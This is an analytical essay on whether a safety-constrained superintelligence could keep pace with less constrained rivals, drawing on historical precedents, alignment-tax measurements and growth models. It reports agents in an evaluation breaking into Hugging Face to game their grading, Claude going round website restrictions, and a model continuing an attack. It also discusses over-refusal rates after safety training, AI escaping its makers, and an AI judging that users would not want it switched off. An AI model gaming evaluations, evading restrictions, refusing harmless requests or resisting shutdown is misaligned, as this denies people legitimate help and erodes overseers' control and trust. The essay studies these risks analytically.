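### When the owner no longer decides

A stolen nuclear weapon needs maintenance to remain dangerous. Most modern warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by about 5% a year, so technicians have to replace it. An airliner needs fuel, pilots and spare parts. If the owner of a dangerous tool goes bankrupt or changes their mind about using it, the tool soon stops being a threat.

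In the earlier cases, a rival programme ended when its government ended it. An AI system that had escaped its maker's control might continue without the maker. It would still depend on people at first, because it would need chips, electricity and someone to keep the power stations running. But it might earn money and rent computers, or persuade people to help. The less constrained rivals that a constrained superintelligence has to coexist with could therefore include systems whose makers want to regain control of them.

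This also weakens threats. Fear of retaliation restrained Germany's use of gas because the people who felt it could keep the gas in storage. If a country threatens the owners of an AI system that no longer obeys them, the owners may be afraid but unable to comply. The threat can still help earlier, by making owners more careful not to lose control. Whether anyone could deter or bargain with the system itself is a separate problem.

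### Germs, which spread without planning

Pathogens fall between tools and agents. A virus has no goals and makes no plans, but it copies itself and changes in ways that sometimes defeat the measures against it.

In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in quarantined pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. It reached the mainland that October, probably on flies, and spread across much of the country. The virus didn't need people to sustain or direct it, and they had no way to recall it.

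The recombinant DNA guidelines called for secure laboratories and for bacteria that could not survive outside them. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss produced a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients scarce in nature and died when exposed to bile. This is a precedent for building a constraint into something that reproduces and might evolve out of it. The constraint also made the strain less useful, because it grew poorly and many scientists disliked working with it.

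Biological containment can work because evolution is a blind search. If one bacterium in a hundred million resists one drug, one in a hundred million resists another, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only about one in 10 quadrillion resists both. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Bacteria rarely acquire both kinds of resistance one at a time, because resisting one drug doesn't save them from the other. But an agent that plans can take a step that is useless by itself in order to make the next one possible. Several layers of protection will therefore be much less effective against a capable agent than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

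Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, after it had killed hundreds of millions of people, by finding each outbreak and vaccinating everyone around it. They succeeded because they could plan and the virus could not anticipate what they would do. A superintelligence could also plan, so this success is more encouraging for fighting other pathogens than for constraining a superintelligence.

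### Why tools tend to become agents

If people could build superintelligence as a tool and keep it that way, most of these difficulties would disappear. Gwern gives two reasons to think people won't do this.

The economic reason to build agents is that they save their owners the trouble of acting. Someone who asks for directions usually wants to reach the destination, and would prefer a car that drives there. Human approval also becomes more of a burden as machines improve. If human approval takes half the time in a trading decision, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that if a step takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast.

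If a machine takes nine minutes to do a task and a human takes one minute to approve it, removing the human saves 10% of the time, and a cautious company might not bother. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, it finishes in about five seconds. The one-minute approval is then almost the entire delay, and removing it makes the whole task 12 times faster.

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they chose between moves the computer suggested. Gwern says that from about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misclicks.

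Gwern's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, or how long to think about a problem, learns more from the same resources. An experiment that adapts to its early results can beat one with a fixed design by 50% or more. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can refrain from acting and just answer questions. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has learned when to refrain. People worry about agents because they might not learn this.

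The history of language models is mixed evidence for the claim that more capable AI systems become agents. Much of these models' ability came from predicting fixed collections of text without taking actions, so a system can evidently become very capable without agency. But Gwern points out that GPT-3, an early model trained this way, was already good at imitating agents, and companies have since trained such models to carry out long tasks by themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training it to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

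The task itself might also push a tool toward becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a scenario in which an owner asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most powerful of them. The best plan may therefore have the AI do much more than give advice, and an owner who follows that plan turns the tool into an agent.

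The economic argument seems strong to me only as a claim about pressure.

Law, fear of accidents and unreliability can all slow the shift from tools to agents, as Gwern accepts. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI inherently favours automation. They argue that developers could put more effort into systems that help people work, and that some attempts to automate all labour are also economically unpromising. They may be right about most of the economy, but a general preference for tools wouldn't be enough to protect a constrained superintelligence if even a few rivals built powerful agents.

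### The case that AI can remain a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes the best case that people can keep control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that capability has to bring power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power, so they concentrate on giving it acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on withholding power from it.

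Companies can constrain an AI system in many ways. They can give it access only to what its job requires, which security engineers call least privilege. They can make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold, and have simpler, more reliable AI systems watch it. Human approval of every action plays little part, because Narayanan and Kapoor say it usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses to a less safe competitor. They agree with Gwern on that point. Their system could act on its own all day and still be a tool in the sense that matters here, as long as it stopped when it reached a limit.

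Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to hand over control slowly, so a robot that stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them quickly would never get a more important job. But a system might behave well only until it has enough power that it no longer needs to. They regard this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to detect deception. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling a system without alignment, or giving it acceptable goals, doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

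All this depends on the essay's stated premise that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. A superintelligence could make that premise false. People helped by a superintelligence would need some way to control it, and people helped by a weaker AI might be overmatched. So the essay is good evidence that people can keep fairly advanced AI under control, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which its authors don't expect. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. The 2025 newsletter sounded more confident, arguing that many limits on AI lie outside the system and would survive even such a discontinuity.

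In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in an evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that known control methods would have prevented the incident, and that the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. But they now call control an unsolved problem that needs heavy investment to keep up with more capable agents.

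Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. The company disclosed in October that its AI model, Claude, had worked around restrictions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security incidents it reported in July and September.

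These cases show that the distinction between tools and agents already applies to existing systems, since Claude met a restriction and, at least sometimes, went round it. They don't show that Claude had any lasting aim of its own. Even in the more serious incidents, Anthropic found that its models kept to the exercises they had been set, hid nothing, did not coordinate with other agents and in some cases tried to stop. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, one model still continued its attack. Getting past a website's restrictions is also very different from surviving without one's maker or competing with a state. We can't tell from incidents like these whether a superintelligence would do those things or whether its makers might by then have trained it not to evade restrictions.

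### Soldiers, mercenaries and a company

History has precedents for constraining agents. Rulers have always had to rely on armed people who could turn on them.

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of young Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Many of his other troops had deserted him in an earlier war against his relatives, and he wanted soldiers who had no family or faction in Egypt. These slave soldiers, or mamluks, trained for years and then gained their freedom, but they remained attached to the master who had raised them. They served al-Salih loyally until he died in November 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and then played a large part in defeating the crusaders. When al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived and began to promote his own men over them, a group of mamluks killed him in May 1250. By the end of July one of their officers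 was sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1516–17.

The constraint on the mamluks worked while al-Salih was alive, but their loyalty was to him and did not pass to his heir. He had also armed them because he had rivals to fight, and his son could hardly have disbanded them during an invasion. Competition gave the mamluks their power, and Gwern expects it to do much the same for AI agents.

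Mercenaries had weaker ties to their employers. In 1447 the new republic of Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He made his own deal with Venice a year later, besieged Milan, and became its duke in 1450. Venice managed its captains better, and no mercenary ever took over the city. It offered them long contracts, sent civilian commissioners with them, and in 1432 beheaded its own commander, Carmagnola, on suspicion of treachery.

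The East India Company, which England chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, overcame the constraints set by Bengal's rulers but eventually came under Parliament's control. The rulers of Bengal let it trade there on conditions. In 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected to its fortifications and seized Calcutta. The Company retook the city, conspired with one of his commanders and defeated him at Plassey in 1757. By 1765 it was collecting Bengal's taxes. Parliament, thousands of miles away, imposed regulation in 1773, when the Company needed a loan, put a government board over it in 1784, and transferred its rule in India to the Crown in 1858.

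Parliament had leverage over the Company that the nawab lacked, because the Company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain and its officers hoped to retire there with their fortunes. The Company could do terrible harm in India but could not threaten Britain, so Parliament could take 85 years to bring it under control. Bengal had much less time and lost its independence within about a decade.

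### Did those checks need rough parity?

Masters can control agents stronger than themselves for a very long time. In many democracies, the army has obeyed parliament for generations, even though a single battalion could overpower the members of parliament. This is a real point in favour of constraining superintelligence.

Constraints on armies work partly because soldiers have similar abilities, so a general who wants to seize power needs thousands of people to go along with it. Each of them may refuse or inform on the rest. Torges argues that this independent judgement prevents a single illegal order from causing a catastrophe, and that replacing soldiers with AI could remove it. A superintelligence that could run thousands of copies of itself might not need to persuade anybody.

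Other checks depend on ability in different ways. Pay restrains an agent only while it can't easily get the money elsewhere. Venice's commissioners could watch a captain because they understood war well enough to recognise treachery. People may not understand a superintelligence's actions well enough to do the same. Loyalty doesn't require the two sides to be equally able, and it is the closest human equivalent to giving an AI system acceptable goals. But it can fail badly when circumstances change, as it did for al-Salih's heir.

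Rulers have also used one armed force against another. The janissaries, an Ottoman corps that began as slave soldiers, deposed several sultans and killed some of them. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in Istanbul by ordering loyal artillery to fire on its barracks. He could not have fought the janissaries himself, so he needed other soldiers who were a match for them and would not join them against him.

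People might likewise use one superintelligence to guard against another. This history supports using a guard of about equal ability more than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to have simpler systems watch more capable ones. A constrained superintelligence could perhaps guard against less constrained rivals, as long as its constraints didn't make it much weaker than they were.

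## How much capability would constraints on AI cost?

How much a constraint would weaken a superintelligence depends on how the constraint's effect changes as the system improves. Some constraints cause a one-off delay, such as a month of extra testing before release. Others take a fixed percentage of the system's resources, such as a filter that uses 5% of its computing power however capable it is. Others hold the system back more as it becomes more capable. For example, if a person must approve its actions, waiting for approval takes up more of the total time as the system gets faster.

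In most of the precedents, the burden of safety was either a one-off or a fixed percentage. The locks on NATO's nuclear weapons cost a sum of money, the geneticists' pause delayed research by some months, and certification adds a few years to the development of each new airliner. Nuclear power comes closest to an exception, because its safety costs kept rising for years. But they rose as rules and building practices changed, not as reactors became more intelligent.

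AI researchers usually sort the losses from constraining AI by what the developer gives up. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates performance taxes (the aligned system does worse than an unaligned one), development taxes (researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release). Developers may bear a development tax only once. *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong summary of the essay, suggests that this tax might depend little on model size. If so, it becomes a smaller share of the budget as models get bigger.

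Delay is a harder problem, because a constraint that has no disadvantage once the system is running can still let a rival build one first. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* gives the example of value learning, which means training advanced AI systems to have human values. It rates such systems as very competitive in performance and fairly competitive in cost, but slow to arrive, since they are probably harder to get right than the alternatives.

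### Filters that watch the model

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its performance. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 span much of the range between these extremes.

Safety classifiers, which are small AI systems that watch a larger one and stop dangerous answers, are among the least burdensome constraints. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early set increased the computing power needed to run Anthropic's model by 23.7%. It also led to about 19 more refused conversations in a random sample of 5,000, or 0.38%.

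Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computing power the filter needs by reusing work the main model already does. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, checks every exchange with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the answer. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to the computing power used. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of traffic. But the extra computing power needed fell sharply in about a year.

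Averages like these can hide a large loss of capability for a few users. Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everybody and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. When the classifiers on an earlier version, Fable 5, flagged a request as risky, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of the flagged requests were harmless. In the other sessions, Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos, according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

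For some purposes, though, the safeguards made the better model unavailable. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, and on one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends accepting such losses in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic.

A user whose request goes to the weaker fallback model loses the difference in capability between it and the best model. If the best model improved and the fallback didn't, that loss would grow each year. Anthropic has since moved blocked biology requests to a newer model, Opus 5, which should narrow the gap.

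### Removing a dangerous skill

A separate filter can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the filter. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%.

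The constraint doubled the number of failures and changed the ranking. DeepSeek's rival open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so Moonshot's model would have beaten it without the constraint but fell behind with it. Still, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%, so the company gave up about a sixth of its improvement since then.

General coding ability doesn't seem to have suffered badly. Kimi's technical blog reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those scores don't show how well the model would have done with the hacking material left in.

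How much a missing skill matters depends on what an AI is competing to do. Most of Moonshot's customers don't need a model that is better at hacking, so a constraint on that skill makes almost no difference to them. But a constrained superintelligence might need that skill in a conflict with a less constrained one.

### Training that damages reasoning

Safety training can also damage skills that nobody meant to remove. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and trained it on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests. Its average score on three sets of mathematics and science questions fell from 63.4% to 56.3% when the examples contained long reasoning, and to 32.5% when they contained a short stock thought followed by a refusal. The lower score is below the 40.8% that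 the model scored before it was trained to reason. But the stock refusals were far more effective for safety, cutting harmful answers from 60.4% of the test prompts to 0.8%, while the examples with long reasoning cut them only to 30.8%.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage safety training does to reasoning comes from using text unlike the model's own. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of three sets of safety examples, its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, the score fell only to between 42.3% and 48.7%, still at least nine points below the original, with nearly the same gain in safety.

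Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, nearly removed the loss. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and a gradient determines the direction of each one. Their method calculates one gradient for safety, g<sub>s</sub>, and another for reasoning, g<sub>r</sub>. When the two conflict, which means that their inner product ⟨g<sub>s</sub>, g<sub>r</sub>⟩ is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with

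g̃<sub>s</sub> = g<sub>s</sub> − (⟨g<sub>s</sub>, g<sub>r</sub>⟩ / ‖g<sub>r</sub>‖²) g<sub>r</sub>

The method removes the part of the safety step that would undo improvements in reasoning. Suppose moving east improves reasoning and moving north-west improves safety. The method drops the westward part of the safety step and goes north. This makes the step about 30% shorter, but to a first approximation it doesn't harm reasoning.

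A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.35% on general tests before the training and 73.84% after, while its average safety score rose from 65.8% to 94.3%. However, the training also made a 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests. On harmless prompts that test for excessive caution, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3%. A version trained without extra harmless examples refused 47.7%. The main reasoning results for the 7-billion-parameter model probably come from this more cautious version, because its safety scores exactly match those in the main results.

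*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods of this kind reduce the loss of capability but leave a slight drawback. That still seems about right.

### Waiting for people

Requiring human approval makes a system wait for a person, which filters and safety training do not. It could eventually reduce capability more than any other constraint, because AI systems are getting faster while people are not.

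Suppose a project takes people 100 days, 5 of which go to decisions that a constraint reserves for humans. An AI system does the other 95 days of work 100 times faster, in 0.95 days. The whole project then takes 5.95 days, which is about 17 times faster than before. A rival that lets its AI make the decisions too finishes in one day, which is 100 times faster.

This is Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to trading firms. If a share h of the original time must stay human and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole runs

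1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. With h at 5%, the gain can't pass 20 times however fast the AI becomes.

| Speed of the AI compared with people | Gain with 5% kept human | Gain with no human step | Share of speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 10 times | 31% |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 100 times | 83% |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 1,000 times | 98% |

The approval rule is the same in the first row and the last, but the share of the system's speed lost to it rises from a third to nearly all. This makes approval a clear example of a constraint whose burden grows with capability. The rival's lead is 1 + h(s − 1), which has no upper limit. Whether such a lead would decide a contest also depends on how long it lasts.

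Five days may even be too few. People have to understand what they are approving, and a system that plans better than they do may propose things that take them longer to understand. They could speed up by approving decisions in batches or checking only a sample, but that would give up part of the constraint and, taken far enough, would lead to the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

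### Can safety pay for itself?

Some safety work has made AI systems more capable. In 2022 OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions, using people's judgements of their answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Safety researchers had helped to develop the method, and it improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the 2025 survey cites research in which this kind of training made a model worse at translation and reading comprehension.

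People who expect safety work to keep making AI more useful assume that safety and usefulness will continue to require the same things. They did in 2022, because a model that ignored its instructions was both useless and unpredictable. A ban on self-improvement is different, since the system could do more for its owner without the ban. Safety work that raises performance also won't give careful developers a lasting advantage, because careless rivals will copy it for the performance alone. Careful developers lose nothing by doing such work, but the constraints that still separate them from their rivals will be the ones that don't improve performance.

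Another argument is that unreliable systems are worth less, so developers who neglect safety will lose customers. This argument has some merit. Moonshot advertised that false claims on its own stress test had fallen from 23.4% to 8.3% between its two models, presumably because customers care about reliability.

But reliability has to be worth a great deal to make up for a large difference in speed. In the 100-day project, the unconstrained rival is about six times faster. If it can recognise a failed attempt and start again, it stays ahead unless it fails more than 83% of the time. This calculation no longer applies if one failure can wipe out a company's records or kill its customers. So the argument assumes that failures do lasting damage and that the damage falls on the owner, as it did on Boeing. It also assumes that dangerous systems look unreliable, but a system that faithfully serves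 one owner at everybody else's expense loses none of its value to that owner.

The best way to reduce waiting for humans is to have trusted AI do the overseeing. Anthropic's filter already works this way. A probe reads everything, a classifier reads a small part, and no person has to approve an answer before the user sees it. If AI overseers reduced the human share of the 100-day project from 5% to 0.5%, the whole project would run about 67 times faster instead of 17, and the maximum speedup would rise from 20 times to 200. Removing the human step entirely would remove that limit, but the constraint would be only as good as the AI enforcing it.

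This assumes that people can find an overseer capable enough to judge the work and honest enough to report what it finds. A weaker system is easier to trust but also easier to fool, while an equally capable one may itself need as much oversight as the system it checks.

Developing a trustworthy overseer also takes time, and a rival may not wait. Delegating alignment research to AI shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks it very important that AI systems do this research, because human researchers are "too scarce and slow". He adds that even if AI does most or all of the work, the amount of time it has still matters.

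### When the overseer is the weaker party

Current figures are good evidence that constraints on misuse can impose little burden, and that engineers can reduce that burden further. They are weaker evidence about the burden of a strong constraint, because companies tend to deploy the safeguards whose burden they can accept. Cunningham and colleagues say that overhead and refusals limited the use of the original classifiers. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain significant alignment taxes. If he is right, the safeguards in use would impose little burden even if more demanding ones imposed a large one, just as the treaties that states keep tend to be the ones that are easy to keep.

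Researchers also have to measure a constraint at several levels of capability to tell whether it causes a fixed percentage loss or one that grows as AI improves. When an AI system works only twice as fast as people, leaving people the work that took 5% of the original time reduces the overall speed by less than 5%. Someone who measured the constraint only at that point could easily mistake the loss for a fixed percentage.

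Sun and colleagues come close to doing this, since they applied their method to models of very different sizes. The average score on general tests rose by 1.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 for one with 7 billion and rose by 0.5 for one with 14 billion. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, scored 1.3 points lower on a test of general knowledge. The loss of capability did not clearly grow with model size. The method also relied on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to grade the answers, although GPT-4o is much worse at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1. So a weaker overseer can sometimes train a stronger system with little loss of capability.

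Recognising a harmful answer is far easier than solving a hard mathematical problem. A constrained superintelligence would stay competitive under human approval only if checking its work remained much easier than doing it. This seems likely in some fields. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. Nobody has to follow such a proof to trust it, so the human share of the work could be close to zero. But there is no proof checker for a plan to reorganise an economy or for a superintelligence's proposal to redesign itself.

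## When does a small handicap decide a competition?

A runner who is 10% slower than her opponent will lose a marathon from a level start but win it with a five-kilometre head start. Over 100 kilometres, she would lose even with the same head start, because her opponent would catch her at the 50-kilometre mark. The effect of a constraint that slows a superintelligence depends in much the same way on how far ahead the superintelligence starts and how long the contest lasts.

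The constrained side might well start far ahead. If most governments and large companies accepted a constraint on AI, they would begin with most of the world's chips, factories and money, leaving very little for an unconstrained rival.

### A slower side with a head start

Suppose an unconstrained rival's resources grow at a rate g, and the constrained side's grow at (1 − t)g, where t is the handicap. The constrained side starts R times larger. After T years the rival has grown by a factor of e<sup>gT</sup> and the constrained side by e<sup>(1 − t)gT</sup>, so the constrained side's lead has shrunk from R to Re<sup>−tgT</sup>. The lead disappears when this equals 1, which happens after

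T = ln R / (t g)

The rival doubles in size every ln 2 / g years, so it catches up after doubling log₂(R) / t times. If the constrained side starts 100 times larger, log₂(R) is about 6.6.

| Handicap | Rival's doublings until it catches up | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 664 | 664 years | 55 years |
| 10% | 66 | 66 years | 5.5 years |
| 50% | 13 | 13 years | 13 months |
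| 90% | 7 | 7 years | 7 months |

An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. A rival growing 10% faster, at 3.3% a year, would need about 1,500 years to overcome a hundredfold lead. This may be one reason modest constraints on past technologies did so little harm to the countries that adopted them. If AI made growth much faster, the same handicap could matter within one government's term of office.

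Halving the handicap doubles the time the rival needs to catch up. To get the same benefit from a larger head start, the constrained side would have to square it, from 100 to 10,000.

A one-off delay is much less harmful than slower growth. If safety testing puts the constrained side two doublings behind where it would have been, its lead falls from 100-fold to 25-fold and stays there. The rival catches up only if the delay is longer than 6.6 doublings.

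### What if growth runs out first?

A rival with a 10% advantage would have to grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> to catch up, and nothing on Earth can grow that much. About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet, roughly 9,000 times the 19 or so terawatts that people use. The world's energy use could double only about 13 times before it equaled all of that sunlight.

Suppose each side's size is proportional to its energy use, and both grow until together they use all the sunlight. With a 10% handicap, the constrained side still has about 97% of the total at that point, and the rival's share has risen from 1% to just under 3%. With a 50% handicap, the rival catches up when total energy use is about 200 times today's, and has about 90% of the total by the time all the sunlight is in use. The two sides end up equal if the handicap is about 35%.

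With a hundredfold head start, a constraint that uses 1% of the computing power would be almost harmless by this measure, but requiring human approval could be disastrous. If approval slowed growth by the same 83% as it slowed the 100-day project in the earlier example, the rival would catch up after doubling eight times.

These results depend on growth stopping once all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is in use. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, which is enough for another 31 doublings. If both sides expanded into space, the handicap at which they finished equal would fall to about 13%, and a rival with a 10% advantage would end up with nearly a quarter of everything. Growth might also continue without more energy, as engineers learn to do more with each unit, or stop much sooner because of a shortage of land or metals.

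### Growth that speeds up

The model also assumes that each side's growth rate stays constant, which may be wrong for AI. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) considers superexponential growth, which gets faster as an economy gets bigger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. With superexponential growth, the leading country might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output. Davidson points out that it could gain complete dominance this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, though he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

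Growth of this kind makes a head start much more valuable. Suppose that a side's growth rate rises by about 7% each time it doubles in size. If a constrained side starts 100 times larger than its rival and its handicap is below about 37%, it grows faster from the beginning and the rival never catches up. But an unconstrained side that starts ahead has the same advantage. A careful competitor that was slightly smaller could fall further and further behind even if its precautions didn't slow it at all.

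Other assumptions are harder to correct with a formula. One is that the handicap is fixed, although some constraints become more burdensome as AI gets faster. Another is that neither side trades with the other, attacks it or copies it. Copying might help the constrained side most, since it has more people and machines to apply a good idea.

### Copying the rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a majority could keep its position by copying a minority's strategy. He imagines that unaligned AI systems, with goals people would not accept, control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group copied whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, each should end up with about as much influence as those systems,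 so people would keep about 99% of the total. They could do even better by working together to shut the AI systems down.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. The second player therefore can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any mark and then use that strategy herself.

Christiano is interested in flexible influence, meaning influence that people can use later for whatever they turn out to want. An AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible will need energy, computers and protection from attack. People who haven't decided what to do with the future need the same things, so their best plans may be nearly identical for a long time.

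In the growth model, this assumption means setting t to zero. The head start then lasts indefinitely, but only because there is no handicap. Anyone who uses the argument to show that a constrained superintelligence could compete still has to explain why its constraints wouldn't stop it from copying its rivals.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the difficulty of aligning AI is the most important. If developers can build very capable systems but can't give them acceptable goals, then people can't copy a rival's plan to build the most capable AI possible, because they would only create another rival. He also worries that an unaligned AI could threaten to kill everybody, and that people might have no equivalent threat to make in return, because the AI might be much less fragile than they are.

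People may also care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does, and so put less effort into controlling that future. Christiano thinks this would probably give the AI a one-time advantage and leave the rest of the argument intact. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Christiano answered that the assumption could also fail because people might give their resources to an unaligned system when it seemed like a good idea at the time.

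Dai also saw a conflict between constraint and competitiveness, because an AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, which a less constrained rival can exploit. Christiano answered that a good AI would follow what its users would want after careful reflection, so it could gather resources whose value they didn't yet understand. But such an AI might also decide that its users, on reflection, wouldn't want to switch it off. It would be more competitive than an AI that obeyed an order to switch off, but people would have less control over it.

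Even a side that can copy every move may not want to. Dai gives an example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two players, A and B, take turns with a button. A player who presses it has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both players lose. A goes first and can press, pass or surrender, and then B has the same choice. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

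B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A also values winning at 3, but she values a victory for B at 2. If A passes, B will press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60% of 3) and not pressing is worth only 1.5 (half of 3). A would then get 1.2 (60% of 2). Pressing the button herself is worth 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders, even though she has the same button as B and the first turn.

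Strategy-stealing arguments work for contests in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Here both can lose, and A minds that more than B does. A fair objection is that people would hardly value a hostile superintelligence's victory at two-thirds of their own, as A values B's. But if A values B's victory at less than 1.8, she presses the button herself, and there is a 40% chance that both lose. A constrained side that copies a reckless rival's strategy to stay in the contest sometimes has to become reckless too.

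### When attack is easier than defence

A rival doesn't need to catch up if it can defeat a larger opponent. If the leader starts R times larger and a force can beat one k times its size, the rival has to overcome a lead of R/k instead of R. When k is 10, a rival that starts 100 times smaller and has a 50% advantage in growth is ready to attack after about 7 doublings, half as many as it would need to draw level. When k is 100, it is ready from the start. By an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. If that held for AI, the rival would need between 16 and 17 doublings.

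Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* that bad AI systems that had escaped human control would have an easier task than good systems trying to stop them. The escaped systems could steal, spread disinformation, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and they would not need agreement from many people with different beliefs and goals. If people built powerful AI before learning to control it, there might even be a period with no good systems to stop the bad ones.

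The constrained side could copy some of these tactics, such as theft, if it gave up the constraints that forbid them. Copying others wouldn't help it. A pandemic harms people but leaves computers running, so releasing a second one would be no defence against a rival that released the first.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on how the law limits defensive AI. A company is liable for what its defensive AI does, so the AI can't break into other people's servers to chase an intruder. It also may not be able to stop a rival that is taking over by entirely legal means. A government could give defensive AI wider powers by running it as part of the police, the army or the security services. But those powers might threaten citizens, and the AI's own goals matter more as it becomes more powerful.

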